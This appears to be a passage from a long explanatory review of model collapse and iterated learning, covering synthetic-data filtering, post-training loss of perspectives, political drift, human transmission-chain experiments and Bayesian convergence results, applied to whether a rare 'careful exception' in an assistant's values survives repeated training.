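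Companies that train on web text could run into the same problem. One company might select for assistants that ask a worried question, while another selects for assistants that never pry, and each would collect some of the other's selected outputs from the web. But the image experiment used only two models, with directly opposed preferences, so we can't tell from it how often this happens on the web.

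### What a filter treats as odd

Developers also run automatic filters over generated data to remove errors, and these can wrongly remove rare behaviors too. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider organizations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records. Each organization checks synthetic data against its own small set of real cases, so it keeps examples that resemble those cases and discards valid examples of cases it has rarely seen.

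They prove that such a filter can undo one of the main protections against collapse, which is to keep all earlier data and add new samples to it. In a simple bell-curve model, this protection normally stabilizes the variance. With 200 samples per generation, the formula they cite implies that about 99% of the original variance survives on average, however long the process runs. But if a filter always keeps the samples closest to one fixed target, the variance falls to zero even when no old data is discarded, because the new batches cluster around the target and eventually outnumber everything else.

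A filter for ordinary good behavior could remove the careful exception. The assistant is supposed to keep secrets but reveals one here, so a scorer that compared this response with thousands of normal conversations would probably mark it as a privacy violation. A scorer whose reference examples included genuine threats could mark it as correct. Qiao and colleagues tested a similar approach for hospitals, using a shared reference that combines information from several institutions without exchanging their raw data, and found that it reduced the loss of diversity.

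Rule-based filters can be as indiscriminate as statistical ones. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a widely used web corpus whose creators discarded any text containing one of about 400 "bad words". This removed a lot of abuse, but also text in which minority groups had reclaimed some of those words.

Filtering can also favor the tail. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, note that a model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself. They therefore changed training to ignore any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, so that it learns only from less predictable tokens. Over six rounds that combined new human text with regenerated older text, models using this method could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

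Such a filter would give extra weight to the words that distinguish a rare reply from the usual one, provided the rare reply is still in the data, but it would also give extra weight to rare nonsense. In a bell-curve simulation, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues greatly slowed the loss of variance with a threshold of 0.85, but a threshold of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

### Perspectives lost in a single training stage

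Experiments on values and opinions are closer to the worry about the careful exception. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers shape how a model responds. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) toward each side. They left all questions about work and family out of the training to test whether the effects would spread to new topics.

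The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse, meaning that when a prompt doesn't ask for a particular perspective, the model's answers mostly express one and rarely the other. They produced it with RLHF and two other common training methods.

Even a small difference in reward is enough to produce such a collapse. Suppose every answer on one side receives at least $\Delta$ more reward than every answer on the other, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. At the optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of the higher-reward side by at least $e^{\beta\Delta}$. If $\beta\Delta$ is 3, the odds rise by a factor of at least 20, and a view on the other side that the original model expressed 3% of the time drops to about 0.15% or less.

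The models also lost what Dierking and colleagues call steerability, which could have made the narrow default harmless by letting users override it. At first the models could answer from either side when told to. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the instruction. In most failures the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the other view, so it wasn't simply refusing. The decline also occurred when models answered in their own words, but it came later.

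This loss was surprisingly easy to repair. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models whose steerability had fallen almost to zero and trained them briefly to identify which answer matched which view. Steerability rose above 90% on questions the models hadn't seen, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The repair questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the ability can't have been deeply erased. A student trained only on such a model's everyday answers might be harder to repair, because those answers would rarely express the other view.

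Dierking and colleagues measured all of this within one training stage, not across successive models. They also trained directly against the view that disappeared, whereas the careful exception is at risk mainly because it may be missing from the next model's training data. Their result is strong evidence that one-sided rewards remove alternatives, including on topics outside the training data, but it doesn't show that omission alone would remove them.

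### Political slant over generations

Post-training can also give a model a political slant before any repeated training begins. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News Articles*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. Models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias, unlike models that had only been pre-trained. A developer who used the articles as training data would pass that bias on, but Trhlik and Stenetorp didn't test what would happen to it in a second generation of models.

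Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tracked political slant over 20 generations. They made five datasets of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each generation they fine-tuned a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on a growing pool of tweets, then added its output to the pool. Another model rated the political lean of the output.

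Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets became less common and neutral ones more common, while the share of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same. One would expect this if the process removes extremes first.

Very left-wing or right-wing data produced a weaker average bias in the same direction. Moderately left-wing data produced a stronger left-wing bias, and moderately right-wing data produced a slight left-wing one. Kovač and colleagues didn't separate the effects of chance, decoding and the models' existing leanings, but chance alone shouldn't favor one side.

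In another experiment, the drift went the other way. Jarvis and colleagues report that when Wang, Wu and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on a politically balanced set of US news, the model came to favor right-leaning media (*Bias Amplification*, 2025). Together with the senators' tweets, this suggests that the direction of drift depends on the model and dataset, so a developer can't assume that whatever replaces a lost opinion will be neutral.

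The amount of drift also depends on the data. Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains of models on 800 sets of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Chains trained on sets with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and diversity over the generations. Chains trained on higher-quality sets tended to lose less. In most of the analyses, those trained on sets that covered a wider range of meanings also tended to lose less.

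In models trained on all three kinds of text together, the properties of one kind seldom affected the others. Of 21 statistically significant relationships, only three crossed from one kind of text to another. Losses in one area might therefore stay confined to it. If the careful exception appeared only in workplace conversations, abundant human writing on other subjects might do little to preserve it.

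### Minority languages and rare forms

The same pressures could affect whole communities of speakers. Jarvis and colleagues argue that minority languages and viewpoints will disappear first because they are already rare in most training data. Generated text can also outnumber human text sooner where little human text exists. Writing with AI takes little effort, so a small language might end up with less synthetic text than English overall but a higher proportion of it.

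Their own experiment offers only tentative support. They measured GPT-2's perplexity on sentences in several languages, then added generated sentences to the data. They report that the less common languages shifted most. But Swedish and Polish changed the most, even though Albanian and Indonesian, which started with higher perplexity than English and French, were presumably further out in the tail. They also added synthetic data only once and did not test later generations.

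Jarvis and colleagues raise a good objection to their own argument. People usually tell a model which language to use, or write to it in that language, so Albanian isn't an alternative to English in every sentence. As with dangerous secrets, a behavior can be rare overall and still be the normal response when the situation calls for it.

Rare forms within a language lack this protection. In *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), Vanmassenhove describes earlier experiments with machine translation. French distinguishes a male president, *président*, from a female one, *présidente*, but translation systems disproportionately used the masculine form to translate the English "president". When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on generated translations, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared completely from the systems' output.

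## What chains of human learners show about simplification

Sampling and selection can remove a behavior, but they don't determine what a learner does instead. The argument's second premise is that learners replace the lost behavior with something simpler. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on how people pass on languages.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, define iterated learning as a process in which someone acquires a behavior by observing it in another person who acquired it the same way. For example, children learn to talk from adults who learned as children. No child hears every sentence a language allows, so each has to work out the language from a limited set of examples. Researchers call this limit the transmission bottleneck. When the examples fit more than one possible language, the one a child learns depends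 on the child's prior, or inductive bias, which is whatever the learner favors before seeing any data.

### An alien language passed down ten learners

Kirby and colleagues had volunteers learn an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, moving horizontally, bouncing or spiraling. The first learner in each chain saw labels that were random strings of two to four syllables, so knowing the label for a red bouncing square didn't help them guess the label for a blue one.

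Each learner studied a random 14 of the 27 pictures with their labels, seeing each pair six times, and then typed a label for all 27, including the 13 they hadn't studied. These answers became the language for the next learner. Nobody guessed that they were part of a chain, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures. They were trying to copy the language and had no reason to improve it.

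Four chains of ten learners began with 27 distinct labels each and ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4. Most of the loss came early, and by the third learner no chain had more than ten labels. The languages also became much easier to learn. Toward the end of some chains, learners perfectly reproduced the labels for all 27 items after studying only 14 of them.

They could do this because the remaining labels followed rules. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was *tuge*, everything that spiraled was *poi*, and the labels for bouncing objects depended on their shape. Two generations earlier, most spiraling objects were already *poi*, but blue spiraling triangles and squares were *tupin*, and red ones were *tupim*. One learner later, only the blue triangle and the red square were still exceptions, and after the next learner they were *poi* as well.

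This small example shows both parts of the worry about values. Any given picture had a 48% chance of being left out of a learner's training, so chance determined which exceptions reached the learner. The labels that replaced the lost exceptions weren't random, though, because a learner who had seen several spiraling objects labeled *poi* would naturally guess *poi* for a new one.

Color distinctions eventually disappeared in all four chains. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens", mistaking a loss in transmission for a fact about the original speakers. Someone who learned only from an assistant's ordinary conversations might similarly conclude that it never discloses secrets.

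Copying errors alone don't produce this kind of simplification. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes an experiment in which he and Tamariz had people pass a drawing along a chain. Some participants copied the previous drawing while looking at it, and others drew it from memory. The drawings changed in both conditions but became simpler only when people drew from memory. Tamariz and Kirby measured simplicity by how far standard compression programs could shrink the scanned images.

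### When distinctions have a use

A language with two labels is easy to learn but nearly useless for telling someone which of 27 pictures you mean. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues therefore filtered the training data. If a learner had used one label for several pictures, the next learner saw that label with only one of them, picked at random. Everything else stayed the same, and the participants couldn't have known about the filter.

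These four chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 distinct labels. Their languages also became easier to learn, but in a different way. In one chain, the labels came to consist of three parts, for color, shape and motion, so a learner who knew the parts could label a picture they had never seen. One irregular label remained in that language at the ninth generation, *renana* for a bouncing red circle.

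An equivalent filter for the assistant that keeps confidences would discard examples in which it treats a dangerous secret like a harmless one. This would stop the wrong response from spreading, but it would help preserve the careful exception only if some correct examples remained or learners could work out the exception from related examples.

The filter was an artificial substitute for the needs of people trying to understand each other. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, modeled those needs directly. Their simulated languages gave each of four meanings one of four possible labels, which allows 256 languages. A degenerate language uses one label for everything, a holistic language has a separate, unrelated label for each meaning, and a compositional language builds its labels from reusable parts.

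The simulated learners had a prior that favored languages with short descriptions. A speaker could also have a preference for avoiding ambiguity. If a label fitted $a$ of the meanings under discussion, the speaker multiplied its weight by

$$\left(\frac{1}{a}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the penalty for ambiguity. There is no penalty at 0, and at 3 a label that fits two meanings gets an eighth of its normal weight. Smith and colleagues started every run with a holistic language. They varied $\gamma$ and whether new learners joined.

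| New learners in each generation | Penalty for ambiguity | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Degenerate language |
| No | Yes | Holistic language |
| Yes | Yes | Compositional language |

Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) reported the same trade-off in simulations and in experiments with people in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. Pairs of volunteers learned an artificial language and used it to communicate. The languages became compositional when new pairs kept learning from earlier ones, but when the same pair kept talking, they settled on unrelated labels, which they had plenty of time to memorize.

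However, new learners may not be necessary for structure. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four people, with no newcomers, communicate in changing pairs about a growing set of meanings. The groups developed compositional languages. Raviv and colleagues argue that agreeing with several partners on a separate label for every new item strains memory, so people look for a system even if they never have to teach it.

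In all of this work, a distinction lasted when losing it caused problems. Treating dangerous secrets like harmless ones seriously harms the person in danger, but that harm affects a model's training only if someone examines how the model responds in such cases and trains it accordingly.

### Why a chain converges to the learners' prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such chains end up. Each learner sees data $d$, chooses a hypothesis $h$ about the language behind them, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. The learners follow Bayes' rule, which combines the prior $P(h)$ with the probability that each hypothesis would have produced the data:

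$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},\qquad P(d)=\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')$$

The result, $P(h\mid d)$, is called the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The prior needn't be innate, since it also includes the effects of limited memory and anything learned elsewhere.

Suppose first that learners sample from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 30% has a 30% chance of being chosen. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior distribution, the data that learner produces have probability $P(d)$. The next learner then chooses $h$ with probability

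$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h)\sum_d P(d\mid h)=P(h)$$

because the probabilities of all possible data sets under one hypothesis add up to 1. So once learners' hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to do so. A standard theorem about Markov chains, which are random processes where each step depends only on the one before, supplies the rest of the proof. As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, it approaches this one distribution from every starting point.

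The starting language therefore has no influence in the long run. Only the first learner learns from it directly, whereas the prior affects every learner. Statisticians use the same alternation between hypotheses and data, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, and the same method works for two rules about confidences. Under rule 1, the simple rule, the assistant never repeats a secret. Under rule 2, the careful rule, it makes an exception for a credible danger. Let $q_{12}$ be the probability that a learner adopts rule 1 after seeing data from rule 2, and $q_{21}$ the probability of the opposite change. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the long-run shares of the two rules, then $\theta_1q_{21}=\theta_2q_{12}$, which gives

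$$\theta_1=\frac{q_{12}}{q_{12}+q_{21}}$$

Now suppose that the two rules lead to different behavior in only 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and that each learner sees $M$ conversations in which the previous learner applied its rule without error. A single dangerous secret in the sample is enough to reveal the rule. The probability that there is none is $z=0.9999^M$, and in that case the learner has only its prior to go on. If the prior gives the simple rule a probability of $\alpha$, then

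$$q_{12}=\alpha z,\qquad q_{21}=(1-\alpha)z,\qquad \theta_1=\alpha$$

Larger samples slow the change, but the simple rule's eventual share is $\alpha$ whether each learner sees 10,000 conversations or a million. The careful rule also never disappears for good. The prior gives it some probability, so a learner who sees no dangerous secrets may still adopt it, whereas under pure resampling a lost behavior cannot return.

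### How a weak preference becomes a strong one

The outcome is very different if learners always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which Griffiths and Kalish call maximizing. Suppose the prior gives the simple rule 60%. A maximizing learner who sees no dangerous secrets will always adopt that rule, so $q_{12}=z$ and $q_{21}=0$. Without errors in the data, the chain eventually reaches the simple rule and stays there, and it would get there just as fast if the prior gave that rule 51% or 99%.

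The table shows the probability that a learner follows the simple rule when the chain began with the careful rule and the prior probability of the simple rule is 60%.

| Conversations per generation | How learners choose | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Sampling | 22% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 | Maximizing | 37% | 99% | practically 100% | 100% |
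| 50,000 | Sampling | 0.4% | 3.9% | 29% | 60% |
| 50,000 | Maximizing | 0.7% | 6.5% | 49% | 100% |

Errors weaken this result because they sometimes lead a learner back to the less favored language. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, each learner sees one observation. If the two languages agree in half of all situations and speakers make errors 5% of the time, the formula gives the favored language a long-run share of about 95% among maximizers, for any prior on that language between 50% and 95%.

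In many earlier simulations, languages became regular only when learners saw few examples, yet the theory of sampling learners implied that the number of examples shouldn't matter in the long run. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths resolved this conflict in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* by using maximizing learners, for which the number of examples does matter in the long run.

Their model language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as different ways of forming a plural. The language is completely regular if all four meanings share a class. The prior favored regularity only slightly, making any particular regular language about 1.7 times as probable as any particular language with four different classes. Learners saw 3, 6 or 10 examples with an error rate of 5%. Adding up the probabilities of all the languages of each kind gives these shares:

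| Kind of language | Prior | 10 examples | 6 examples | 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class for everything | 2% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| One class with a single exception | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Anything less regular | 76% | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |

The weak preference became very strong, and it grew more when learners saw fewer examples. But with ten examples, languages with a single exception were more common than under the prior. This is probably because the exception involved a quarter of all meanings, so a learner who sees ten random examples will miss it only about 6% of the time. With three examples, the chance of missing it is 42%.

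Frequency matters for the same reason. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the common ones were more often irregular. English has the same pattern. Its ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses. Speakers hear "went" often enough to learn it, but an equally irregular verb that came up once in a lifetime would probably become regular.

Whether real learners sample or maximize is unclear. Griffiths and Kalish note that people's choices often match probabilities, as sampling would imply, but that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as maximizing. If that interpretation holds for language models, a slight preference for the simple rule could eliminate the careful one.

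The theory doesn't guarantee simplification, because a chain moves toward whatever its learners favor, which may not be the simpler option. Griffiths and Kalish ran simulations in which the prior gave compositional languages a combined probability of either 50% or 1%. With sampling learners, compositional languages were common under the 50% prior and rare under the 1% prior. With maximizing learners, they never appeared under the 1% prior.

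So the second premise depends on which rule a student model favors when its training examples fit more than one. In the two-rule example, if a general concern for safety made maximizing learners favor the careful rule, they would adopt it even after a sample with no dangerous secrets.

### Random variation and predictable exceptions

Experiments on regularization, in which learners replace exceptions or unpredictable variation with a general rule, also give evidence of what people favor. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reviews many of them. In an early series, Hudson Kam and Newport taught children and adults artificial languages in which some elements varied at random. Six-year-olds tended to settle on one form and drop the others, while adults were more likely to reproduce the variation.

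Adults also regularize language over several generations of learners. Smith and Wonnacott taught people a small language for describing moving animals, in which the plural marker varied unpredictably between *fip* and *tay*. Most learners reproduced the mixture fairly faithfully. But when Smith and Wonnacott passed the language down chains of five learners, the choice of marker became more and more predictable.

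Some chains moved toward using a single marker. More often, both markers survived, but each noun came to take only one of them, so the variation became predictable. This probably began by accident, when one learner used *fip* slightly more often with some animals and the next learner exaggerated the difference.

Reali and Griffiths ran a similar experiment on names for objects and also estimated the prior behind people's choices. According to Smith and colleagues, the best-fitting prior was U-shaped, meaning people expected any given name to be used either nearly always or nearly never. A learner with this prior can still reproduce an even mixture after seeing enough of it, but a chain of sampling learners will drift toward the extremes, as the convergence theorem predicts.

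The careful exception depends on whether someone is in danger, much as a plural marker can depend on the noun, so it isn't random. Smith and colleagues report that adults can learn quite complex patterns of this kind. Learners should therefore be less likely to regularize the exception away if they can see what triggers it.

Learners can't always see why a rare behavior occurred. Suppose a training set contained three disclosures, but the developer had cut out the earlier messages that held the evidence of danger. A learner might reasonably treat all three as errors. Smith and colleagues also report that adults regularize far more when they have reason to think that variation comes from a speaker's mistakes.

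Participants in these experiments learned labels, plural markers and drawings, and none of the experiments tested values. Researchers have used similar chains to study stories, music and social stereotypes. Stereotypes are closer to values, but they are beliefs about groups of people, so experiments on them don't test whether someone keeps weighing two considerations against each other.

Values could be simplified more or less than labels. In closely matched tasks, people preferred regularity more strongly with language than with other material, so language experiments may exaggerate how much other behavior would be simplified. An exception with an obvious purpose is also easier to reconstruct than an arbitrary word like *tupin*. But the learners in Kirby, Cornish and Smith's experiment had roughly even odds of seeing each picture, while a student model might see no examples of dangerous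 secrets.

### Several teachers and outside evidence

In most of these experiments, each learner had a single teacher, whereas people learn a language from many speakers. Smith and colleagues simulated learners who pooled the output of 2, 5 or 10 people from the previous generation. The language had two plural markers, one of them used two-thirds of the time. In chains with one speaker per generation, this proportion drifted widely, and the choice of marker came to depend on the noun. With ten speakers, the original proportion was fairly well preserved after five generations.

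Pooling input from several speakers helps because they make different accidental errors, which tend to cancel out. In the simulation, pooling slowed regularization even when each learner strongly preferred regularity. But when each learner followed one particular speaker instead, such as someone of the same age and social class, each line of speakers regularized as quickly as a chain with one speaker per generation.

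A large population doesn't by itself change the long-run outcome. Griffiths and Kalish prove that if everyone learns from one randomly chosen member of a very large population, the share of people using each language approaches that language's long-run probability in a single chain.

Their proof assumes that all learners have the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarizes work by Navarro and colleagues on chains that mix learners with different biases. The variants favored by the more strongly biased learners tended to prevail, though indirectly. A few learners who strongly prefer the simple rule could thus affect a chain in which most prefer it only mildly.

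The standard theory also assumes that learners get all their evidence from earlier learners. In reality, people can often check what they learn against the world. Someone taught never to repeat a secret might hear of a case in which silence led to a death. If every learner gets the same outside evidence $e$ in addition to the previous learner's data, the convergence proof still works, but with a new distribution in place of the prior:

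$$P(h\mid e)\propto P(e\mid h)\,P(h)$$

A chain of sampling learners then converges to what a single learner would conclude from the outside evidence alone. Suppose the prior gives the simple rule 60%, but each learner also sees evidence that is ten times as probable under the careful rule. The odds for the careful rule rise from 4:6 to 40:6, so its long-run share rises from 40% to 87%. Maximizing learners in the error-free example would all end up with the careful rule. But the evidence has to reach every generation, because evidence that only the first learner sees has no lasting effect on a chain of sampling learners.

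## Language models as links in a chain of learners

Calculations of model collapse and theories of iterated learning describe the same kind of chain, but the calculations assume a learner that only copies frequencies, while the theories assume one that also has a prior. If language models are the second kind, whether a rare behavior survives depends partly on what the model being trained already favors.

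### How a lost behavior can return

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, analyzed a learner who has to estimate how often each of two variants occurs, such as two names for the same object. If one variant appeared $K$ times in $M$ examples, the learner's estimate of its frequency is

$$\frac{K+a}{M+2a}$$

The prior works like adding $a$ imaginary examples of each variant to the real ones. If $a$ is zero, the learner copies the frequencies in the real examples. If $a$ is above zero, a variant missing from those examples still gets probability $a/(M+2a)$, so it can reappear in the learner's output.

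Mutation has the same effect in genetics. The estimate is what a perfect copier would get if each example had a probability of $a/(M+2a)$ of changing into the other variant. *Words as alleles* (2010) shows that a chain of such learners is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift. That model also describes pure resampling, but with mutation, a variant that has disappeared can return.

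If a variant has disappeared and each learner produces as many examples as it saw, the chance that the variant reappears in the next training set is about $1-e^{-a}$. This is 63% if $a$ is 1, 10% if $a$ is 0.1 and 1% if $a$ is 0.01. The size of the training set hardly matters, because a learner that sees more examples without the variant gives it a lower probability but also produces more examples in which it could appear.

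This prior treats both variants alike, so it would pull the careful exception about dangerous secrets toward half of all conversations. A more general student acts as if it had seen $s$ extra conversations, with the exception in a fraction $\pi$ of them:

$$\frac{K+s\pi}{M+s}$$

If $\pi$ is 1 in 10,000, the prior moves the exception's rate back toward its original value. If $\pi$ is zero, the student cannot recover a lost exception, and the prior makes the loss happen faster than it would by chance alone.

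Reali and Griffiths also showed how much people's priors vary between tasks. They taught volunteers two names for each of six objects, showing each object ten times. A single generation seemed to copy what it saw. For example, when one name appeared in four of the ten showings, volunteers later chose it 4.7 times out of ten on average. But in ten chains of five learners, the less common names vanished, leaving every object with a single name by the fourth generation. Fitting the formula to these chains gives an $a$ of 0.045, so a lost name had a 4% chance of returning in the next ten uses.

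Other volunteers watched ten coin flips, then predicted ten more. The chains began with nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, yet in nine of the ten chains the predictions moved toward an even split. In the tenth chain, the first participant predicted ten tails. Later participants saw a coin that only landed tails and kept making lopsided predictions, probably because they thought it was biased.

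The procedure was much the same in both tasks, but people's expectations removed variety in one and restored it in the other. The bias toward a single name was too weak to notice in one generation. A developer who compared a student model only with its immediate teacher could similarly miss a slight bias that would become important over many generations.

### One human example per generation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, derived the long-run outcome for exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes coin flips and bell curves. Each new model trains on $M$ samples from the previous model and $m$ samples from an outside source $q$. If the training method picks the most probable parameters $\theta$ under a prior $p_0$, and $M$ is large, the chain settles into the distribution

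$$p(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)^2\,e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $D$ measures how badly the model fits the outside source. With no outside data, the result is the square of the prior, so parameters that were twice as probable as others at the start become four times as probable. Without a prior or outside data, the chain ends in an absorbing state. Jangjoo and colleagues conclude that simple copying amplifies accidents in the initial data, whereas a prior amplifies biases in the learning method.

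A prior doesn't always prevent collapse. In one counterexample, a model learns the average of a count, with a prior that favors averages near zero. The learned average still falls to zero and stays there unless the training data include some outside data.

A single outside example in each generation can prevent collapse, however large $M$ is. The result appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, and Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* presented it as a possible way around model collapse. But preventing total collapse is much easier than preserving a rare behavior. If a developer added one random human conversation to each training set, and 1 in 10,000 human conversations contained the careful exception, the added conversation would contain it only once every 10,000 generations on average.

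The chain may also settle too slowly for its long-run behavior to matter. In these models, the number of generations needed to settle grows in proportion to $M$, so a chain with 10,000 samples per generation would need thousands of generations. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that their analysis assumes classical statistics, while large neural networks work in a very different regime.

### When one good rule displaces another

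*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models. It divides each generation into three phases. A model first learns from its predecessor's examples (imitation), then uses what it learned on a task (interaction), and finally writes examples for its successor (transmission). The interaction phase can rule out hypotheses that fail at the task. In practice, people, another model or a computer program could carry out this phase by filtering the outputs.

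Let $P_0(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and let $H_{\text{eff}}$ be the set of hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. Ren and colleagues' main proposition is that, after enough generations, all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis:

$$P(h)\to 1\ \text{ for }\ h=h^*,\qquad h^*\ \text{a peak of } P_0(h)\ \text{within } H_{\text{eff}}$$

The peak may be only local, so the hypothesis there need not be the best overall. The proof assumes that every generation has the same prior, learns from examples, and adopts the most probable hypothesis before writing its own examples.

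Suppose a model could follow one of three rules when someone confides a violent plan: warn the intended victim (prior probability 41%), call the emergency services (39%) or stay silent (20%). An interaction phase that tested the model on violent plans would rule out silence. If learners sampled from the remaining two rules, in the long run about 51% would warn the victim and 49% would call the emergency services. Under Ren and colleagues' assumptions, every later model would warn the victim, although calling the emergency services was an equally good rule and nearly as probable.

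Ren and colleagues warn that the loop can discard a good hypothesis whose prior is only slightly lower than the winner's. They suggest either stopping the process early or deliberately adding examples of the weaker hypothesis. Better filtering would not help, because a filter that removes only bad rules keeps both good ones. A filter that tested the model only on ordinary secrets would be worse, because silence would also pass.

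It is uncertain how well the assumptions fit language models. Ren and colleagues argue that a model learning from examples in its prompt behaves roughly as if it first chose the most probable hypothesis. They tested this with a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral each had to infer the rule from a few examples and write new examples for the next round. The results supported the theory, but the models learned only from their prompts, without retraining.

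The assumption of a shared prior fits self-training better than distillation between companies. When researchers in Shanghai trained Alibaba's Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1, the two models came from different training runs and probably had different biases. Ren and colleagues accept that their theory applies only partly in such cases. People also may not choose the most probable hypothesis. In Reali and Griffiths's naming experiment, a model in which learners sample hypotheses instead fitted the data better.

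### Ten generations of self-training

In a 2024 letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, Smith, Kirby and colleagues connected Shumailov and colleagues' results with the human experiments. Smith and colleagues argued that a need to express things could keep models from ending up with either a few uninformative sentences or many uninterpretable ones, according to *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025).

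In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this idea on two language models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started with 50,000 passages of human text. In each of ten generations, they had the current model continue 50,000 short prompts, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on the results. Each learner therefore began with the same prior, as in the theory. They ran every condition five times.

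Researchers tracked 50 grammatical constructions, grouped them by how common they were at the start, and calculated each group's entropy, which is high when sentences are spread evenly over many constructions. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of constructions had only 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter had 88%. Rhetorical questions and clefts (such as "It was the nurse who called") were among the first to fade. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end.

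Constructions that depend on the speaker's intentions or the surrounding conversation lost half their entropy after about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence patterns. Guo and colleagues suggest that language models are better at grammatical form than at using language for a purpose. But most of the constructions that faded early were also rare, and a construction's frequency correlated strongly (0.73) with how long it lasted. We therefore can't tell from the order of loss whether purpose mattered in addition to frequency.

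Verbs give more direct evidence. In a test set of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth, when LLaMA-2 also wrote sentences such as "He goed to the store". Regular forms became more common in German and Turkish too. Rare irregular verbs became regular first, as in human languages, and the relation between a verb's frequency and the loss of its irregular form closely matched published data on people.

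Sampling error is larger for rare words, so chance alone could make rare forms change faster (Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts, 2022). The match with people therefore doesn't by itself show a shared preference for regularity. But chance would not favor "wringed", because people hardly ever write it, so something in the models or the training procedure must have supplied the regular form. This is good evidence that language models can replace a lost exception with a general rule, at least in grammar.

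The five runs also became more alike over the generations, whereas chance alone should have made them diverge. A shared prior would explain this, but so would the shared selection pressure that Guo and colleagues introduced by generating text at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling. At a temperature of 1.0, regular verb forms reached 81% instead of 87%, and the models kept more of their constructions. The text-generation settings therefore account for some of the change, and the experiment can't fully separate their effect from the prior's.

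### Why structure rose and then fell

Guo and colleagues' most distinctive prediction concerned compositional structure, the building of sentences from reusable parts. They measured how closely sentences with similar meanings resembled each other in grammatical form. In LLaMA-2's text, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. An ordinary account of collapse would predict only decline. Iterated learning offers an explanation for the rise, which is that easily learned patterns spread first. But when the learners have no need to communicate, the language eventually becomes too simple to distinguish meanings.

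They then added two filters. One kept a random 70% of the generated passages. The other kept the 70% that scored best when a larger model tested whether a reader could answer questions about the passage, whether the passage's statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

| Measure | Seed text | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, task-based filter |
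|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between meaning and form | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on a test of new sentence combinations | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

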